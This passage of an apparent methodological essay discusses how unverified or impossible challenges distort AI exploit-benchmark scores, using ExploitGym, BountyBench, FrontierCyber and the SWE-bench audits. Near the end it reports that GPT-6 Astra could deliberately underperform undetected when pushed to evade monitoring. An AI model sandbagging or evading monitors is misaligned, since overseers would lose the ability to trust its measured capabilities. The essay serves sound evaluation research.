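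The evaluator could instead switch tagging from synchronous to asynchronous mode, or turn it off, and ask the expert to try again. This may produce a working exploit and a valid challenge, but on a different target. A model that solves it has shown that it can exploit the bug under weaker protection, so the evaluator should report the tagging setting with the result and not present the result as evidence about synchronous tagging.

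Choosing a bug that someone has already exploited on the same protected system leaves the protection in place, but such bugs are unusual. Calif's pair and the graphics driver bugs on the Pixel 8 became known because they could be exploited despite the tags. A test built from them measures whether a model can exploit a weakness in the protection, not how well it would do on a typical overflow. If the exploit is public, the model may also have memorized it.

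Keeping the original challenge takes no extra work, and a model might still solve it where the expert couldn't. The evaluator should label it unverified, record the 40 hours and leave it out of the main score. Keeping it is usually the best choice when the question is whether anyone can get past the protection. The verified challenges are enough for a score that compares models.

### Verifying a random sample

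An evaluator with 200 challenges may not be able to afford an expert for every one. At up to 40 hours each, the full set could take 8,000 hours, but a random sample of 20 would take at most 800.

If the experts solve 12 of the 20, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for the share of all 200 that they could solve within the same budget is roughly 39% to 78%, or about 78 to 156 challenges. Doubling the sample to 40, with 24 solved, would narrow the range only to about 45% to 74%.

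The interval understates the share of challenges that can be solved, because experts can fail at solvable challenges. If three of the eight unsolved challenges have exploits that the experts missed, the solvable share of the sample is 75%, not 60%. The lower limit of 39% is a cautious estimate of the solvable share, but 78% isn't an upper limit, because all eight unsolved challenges and every challenge outside the sample could be solvable.

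The sample has to be random, since experts who pick their own 20 will tend to choose bugs that look promising. It should also include enough challenges with each kind of protection. Suppose half the 200 challenges use memory tagging and half have no special protection, and the experts solved all ten unprotected challenges in the sample but only two of the ten tagged ones. The overall figure would still be 60%, but the interval for the tagged challenges alone would run from about 6% to 51%.

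Sampling also doesn't show which of the other 180 challenges can be solved, so a model's failure on any one of them is as hard to interpret as before.

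## How unverified challenges distort negative results

An evaluator who can't afford to verify every challenge gets a score in which some of the failures may have been unavoidable. Let u be the share of challenges that are impossible, and p the share of the others that the model solves. The score is then:

score = (1 − u) × p

The evaluator sees only the score, and very different pairs of u and p produce the same one.

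| Impossible challenges (u) | Success rate on the others (p) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% |

The first row describes a weak model on a fair test, and the last describes a model that made no mistakes. A score of 20% shows only that p is at least 20% and u is at most 80%.

If every challenge has a working exploit, an agent's score equals its success rate on solvable challenges. BountyBench comes close to meeting this condition, because Zhang and colleagues wrote and checked exploit code for its 40 bugs. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, exploited 13 of them (32.5%), so the 27 it missed were real failures on exploitable bugs. The same agent patched 90% of the bugs, and impossible challenges can't explain the gap between its exploit and patch rates.

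Some readers don't need to separate u from p. A phone maker may ask how many of next year's bugs a certain model could exploit on its tagged phones. That answer should account for bugs nobody can exploit, so the raw score is the right figure if the seeded bugs resemble real ones and the test setup works. But the score applies only to the model tested. A better model can raise p but can't lower u, so forecasting how later models will do requires separate estimates of the two.

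### Bounds from ExploitGym's counts

Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 challenges in two-hour runs with defences off. Its success rate on solvable challenges is between 17.5%, if all 898 are solvable, and 65.7%, if only the 239 that at least one model solved are solvable.

At least 239 of the 898 challenges can be solved, and any of the other 659 may also have an exploit. Further testing can only raise the 239, and each increase lowers the upper bound on the share of solvable challenges that Mythos Preview solved. Mythos Preview's own total stays at 157 in each of the following calculations. The two-hour runs alone solved 190 different challenges, which would have put the bound at 83%. The six-hour runs lowered it to 66%. OpenAI's score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra would lower it to 41%, if the score covers all 898 challenges with defences off and counts only exploits of the seeded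 bugs.

Counting only the challenges that at least one tested model solved also inflates the models' success rates, because it leaves out solvable challenges that every model missed. A model tested alone would score 100% by this measure.

Leaving out a model's own results removes part of this bias. The other models solved 134 challenges in their two-hour runs, and Mythos Preview solved 101 of those, or 75% instead of 83%. Even 75% is probably too high, because the bugs that other models can exploit tend to be easier.

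The overlap between two models' solves is a poor basis for estimating how many challenges are solvable, because the calculation assumes that the models' successes are unrelated, when both tend to solve the easy challenges. Mythos Preview solved 91 of GPT-5.5's 120 challenges, or 76%. If it also solved 76% of all solvable challenges, its 157 solves would imply that only 207 were solvable, but the six-hour runs had already solved more than that. Evaluators therefore still need experts to attempt a random sample.

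With defences on, Mythos Preview's success rate on solvable challenges could be almost anywhere between 5% and 90%, a much wider range than with them off. It solved 45 challenges, which is 5% of 898 if we count every challenge it had not solved without defences as a failure. As few as 50 different challenges may have a proven exploit under defences, and 45 is 90% of those.

### When a model solves nothing

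If a model fails every challenge, the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on its success rate, but only from the solvable challenges. The 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which the model would have had a 5% chance of failing all n solvable challenges. If the challenges are independent, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Solvable challenges among 20 failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
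|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | No bound |

An evaluator who reports "0 of 20, so below 14%" assumes that all 20 challenges are solvable. If only five are, a model that can exploit 40% of solvable bugs will still score zero about 8% of the time. The evaluator needs failures on 29 verified challenges to bring the bound below 10%, and on 59 to bring it below 5%.

The challenges also have to be independent. Twenty bugs that all require the same trick against the same allocator are closer to one challenge than to 20, because a model that can't produce the trick will fail them all. Repeated attempts at one challenge don't count as separate challenges either.

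Irregular recently tested AI models on FrontierCyber, its set of 226 challenges in attacking current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, called Elite. Irregular concludes that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

This accurately describes those runs, but it doesn't establish an upper bound on what the model can do. FrontierCyber has no planted bugs or predefined exploit paths, so an Elite target may have no flaw that anyone could exploit within the rules. Irregular also doesn't give the number of Elite challenges, so readers can't calculate a bound even if they assume that every one is solvable.

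The results for the other groups show why predicted difficulty can't establish whether a challenge can be solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Irregular may have misjudged the difficulty of some challenges, or the Medium group may contain more impossible ones.

### What one failure shows

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can exploit a certain kind of bug. A model with this ability solves a solvable challenge 80% of the time, and a model without it never does. The model tries one challenge and fails.

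Suppose the challenge is certain to be solvable, and the evaluator believes there is a 50% chance that the model is able to solve it. In 100 such cases, the model would be able in 50 and fail in 10 of those, and it would fail in all of the other 50. The model is able in only 10 of these 60 failures, so after seeing a failure, the evaluator should lower the 50% estimate to 17%.

Now suppose the challenge has a 50% chance of being solvable. Of the 50 able models, 25 face an impossible challenge and fail, and five of the other 25 also fail. The 50 models that lack the ability all fail, so able models account for 30 of the 80 failures. After a failure, the evaluator should therefore lower the probability that the model is able only from 50% to 37.5%. The probability that the challenge is solvable also falls to 37.5%. If someone later produces a reference exploit, the probability that the model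 is able drops to 17% without another run.

More failures help only if the doubts about each challenge are independent. If each of five challenges independently has a 50% chance of being solvable, five failures reduce belief that the AI is capable to 7%. On a protected target, though, one question may decide whether all five are solvable, such as whether tagging always stops this kind of overflow. If there is a 50% chance that all five are solvable and a 50% chance that none are, belief is still 33% after five failures, and further failures can't take it below one third. If an exploit or analysis showed that all five were solvable, the same five failures would reduce belief to less than 0.1%.

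### Wrong conclusions about models, protections and progress

In an invented example, an evaluator plants the same 100 bugs in an ordinary build and a tagged build. Ninety are exploitable in the ordinary build and 30 in the tagged build. A model exploits half of the solvable bugs in each, so it scores 45% and 15%.

The 15% score understates the model's skill, because the model solved half of the solvable challenges. A reader comparing the two scores would also conclude that the model is three times worse at attacking tagged targets, although its success rate on solvable challenges is the same in both builds. Any benchmark whose unverified challenges are mostly on protected platforms can produce this kind of false gap between platforms.

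The drop from 45 to 15 also suggests that tagging stopped two thirds of the attacks. In this example it did, since it removed 60 of the 90 exploitable bugs. If tagging had instead left all 90 exploitable and only made the exploits harder to find, the model could still have solved only 15, and tagging would have appeared equally effective. A better model could then exploit up to 75 more bugs. Mythos Preview's drop from 157 to 45 solves in ExploitGym has the same two possible explanations.

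Testing only the tagged build would give tagging even more false credit. Ten of the 100 bugs had no exploit in either build, so tagging should get no credit for them. An evaluator should therefore show that a bug is exploitable without the protection before counting it as one the protection stopped.

Impossible challenges also limit how high scores can go, and no model can score above 30% on the tagged build. If a later model fails only 5% of the solvable challenges instead of 50%, its score rises from 15% to 28.5%, and its overall failure rate falls only from 85% to 71.5%. On a chart of scores over time, progress would seem to level off near 30% when the models were in fact solving almost every solvable challenge.

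GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on OpenAI's newer set of 20 severe V8 bugs from June to August 2026. The difference is not a reliable measure of how much the model had memorised about the older bugs. OpenAI warns that some of the new bugs may not allow code execution under the test's constraints. The two tests also measure success differently, and the new bugs may be harder.

### The audits of SWE-bench

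SWE-bench Verified is a software engineering benchmark whose failures were later examined. It has 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model changes the code based on a description of the problem, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures.

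OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, no model could score above 83.6%. A score of 80.9% would then mean that the model had solved almost 97% of the sound problems, so the apparent stall would have occurred because few sound problems were left to solve.

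Most of the faults were hidden requirements. In one problem, the tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed. In another, the tests checked all three bugs that the original fix had dealt with, but the description covered only one.

Each of the 500 problems OpenAI chose had a reference solution, written by the project's own developers, that passed the tests. That did not make the problems fair, because the developers had written the tests for that particular fix. Similarly, a reference exploit doesn't show that a challenge is fair if the exploit relies on something the model can't learn. Expert review was not enough either, even though three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems in 2024 before OpenAI chose the 500.

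Some models passed faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the required detail from a later version of the software. The score equation assumes that no model solves the impossible challenges, so it overestimates performance on the sound ones when a model does. If a model scored 80.9% and 31 of its successes were among the 82 faulty problems, it solved about 89% of the sound ones, rather than the 97% the equation gives.

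OpenAI then recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the full set). A separate human review, with five engineers reviewing each task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

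An exploit evaluator should not treat that 30% as u. If every broken task were impossible, a model could score at most 70%, but the best score on the 731 tasks was 80.3%. That score leaves about 144 failures, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review called broken. Some faults make a task too easy. The engineers found that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common problem was tests that let an incomplete solution pass. An audit of exploit challenges should record whether each fault blocks valid exploits or lets invalid ones through.

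Both audits examined only suspicious tasks, so more faults may remain among the rest. Their percentages don't apply to exploit challenges, which break for different reasons, but evaluators can use the same method of starting with the challenges that strong models keep failing and finding out why.

### Other reasons for failure

Even on a verified challenge, a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill at writing exploits.

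| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model refuses, or a safety filter blocks it | Count these cases separately and rerun them with filters off |
| The model reaches a limit on time or turns | Rerun the unfinished attempts with a higher limit |
| The model stops early | Rerun with prompts to continue |
| The model is unlucky | Make several independent attempts |
| The test setup is broken | Run the reference exploit in the same environment |

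Safety filters can reduce a model's score to zero. With OpenAI's default filters on and ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in ExploitGym, and the filters blocked it before its first tool call in 88.2% of cases. With the filters off, it solved 120 challenges. Wang and colleagues point out that even when special access removes the filters, a model may still refuse because of its training. Such refusals had little effect on the main results. Excluding GPT-5.4's 36 refusals raises its success rate only from 6.0% to 6.3%.

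Time and turn limits matter more. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the challenges and Mythos Preview on 24%. Limits can also distort comparisons between models. On OpenAI's set of 20 recent V8 bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns, but 11.5% in a run that reached fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, which is about seven times the first score and about 3.4 times the second.

No kind of limit treats all models equally. Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns because a time limit penalises models with slow providers and a cost limit penalises expensive ones. They cite an eightfold difference in how many turns models took within ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Much of that difference comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which stopped after 14 minutes on average. The fastest model still made about 2.6 times as many calls per minute as the slowest, which is a good reason to record both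 turns and time.

The second set of ExploitBench runs, which includes prompts to continue or wrap up, is a useful control for early stopping. Comparing the two sets shows how much of the result depends on persistence. The prompts can also change a model's approach, so an evaluator should report the two scores separately.

A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, so reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to rule this out.

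### Comparisons between models that survive

If two models attempt the same challenges under the same conditions, the ratio of their scores doesn't depend on u, the fraction of challenges that can't be solved, because the factor (1 − u) cancels. Mythos Preview solved 1.31 times as many ExploitGym challenges as GPT-5.5, whether 239 or all 898 are solvable.

The difference in percentage points between the two models' success rates depends on how many unsolvable challenges are in the set. It is 4 points across all 898 challenges but 15 points across the 239 known to be solvable. Failure counts are just as unreliable. Mythos Preview failed 741 of the 898 challenges and GPT-5.5 failed 778, which look almost equal. Among the 239 known to be solvable, Mythos Preview failed 82 and GPT-5.5 failed 119.

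A good statistical test can compare two models using only the challenges that exactly one of them solved. Mythos Preview solved 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. If the two models were equally skilled, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Impossible challenges don't affect this result because neither model solves them.

The models must still be tested under the same conditions, and the published accounts differ on whether they were. Wang and colleagues state that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues state that all models received identical prompts. If the first account is correct, the additional instructions may explain some of Mythos Preview's lead.

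Comparing one model across different platforms is much less safe. Mythos Preview solved 21% of the challenges in everyday programs but only 6% of those in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues give good reasons why kernel exploits are harder, such as unpredictable memory layouts and bugs that depend on timing. But the kernel set may also contain a larger share of impossible challenges. The kernelCTF bugs came with working exploits, so rerunning those exploits in ExploitGym and then scoring these bugs separately would help to distinguish the two explanations.

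An evaluator can still compare two models' relative strengths on each platform. GPT-5.5 solved about two thirds as many challenges as Mythos Preview in everyday programs and 71% as many in V8, but almost twice as many in the kernel (22 against 12). The share of impossible challenges in each group is the same for both models, so it can't explain why GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel. But the kernel counts are small, and each model had only one attempt per challenge.

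### What to report with a negative result

A useful report gives separate scores for verified and unverified challenges. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 60 seeded bugs in tagged phones.

| What the evaluator reports | Example |
|---|---|
| Challenges verified before the test | 20 of 60 |
| How people or models verified them | 14 by a second solver, 4 by the author alone, 2 by another model |
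| Verified challenges solved | 6 of 20 (30%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 52%) |
| Unverified challenges solved | 2 of 40 |
| Challenges with a structural argument that no exploit exists | 10 of the 38 still unsolved and unverified |
| Success rate on all solvable challenges in the set | Between 16% and 36% |

The last row uses all eight solves. At least 22 challenges are solvable, the 20 verified ones and the two others the model solved, so its solve rate on solvable challenges is at most 8 of 22, or 36%. If the structural arguments are correct, at most 50 are solvable and the rate is at least 8 of 50, or 16%. Without those arguments, the lower bound would be 8 of 60, or 13%. For the same eight solves, the range would narrow as new exploits lowered the upper bound and sound proofs of impossibility raised the lower bound.

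This model's verified score should not include the two new solves. They would raise it from 30% to 36% only because the model's own successes determined which challenges were added to the test. For the same reason, any tested model's score should exclude challenges that were verified by its own exploits.

Even the 30% probably overstates how well the model does on solvable challenges in general, because experts are more likely to verify the easier ones. The evaluator should report how they chose which challenges to verify.

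If the model had solved nothing, the evaluator could report an upper bound of 14% on its solve rate from the 20 verified challenges, provided they are independent. The 40 unverified challenges would not tighten that bound. The evaluator could fairly summarize the result as "no exploit found", followed by the time limit, the number of attempts, the refusals and the exact protection settings, but would not know enough to say "the protection held".

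Any warning about solvability should appear beside the score. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that a perfect score on its newer V8 set may be unattainable, but the results table shows 39.0% without that warning.

The evaluator should also publish each challenge's status with a date, so that later work can correct the result. If an expert exploits one of the 38 remaining challenges a year later, the number known to be solvable rises to 23 and the model's upper bound falls from 36% to 35%, without anyone running the model again.
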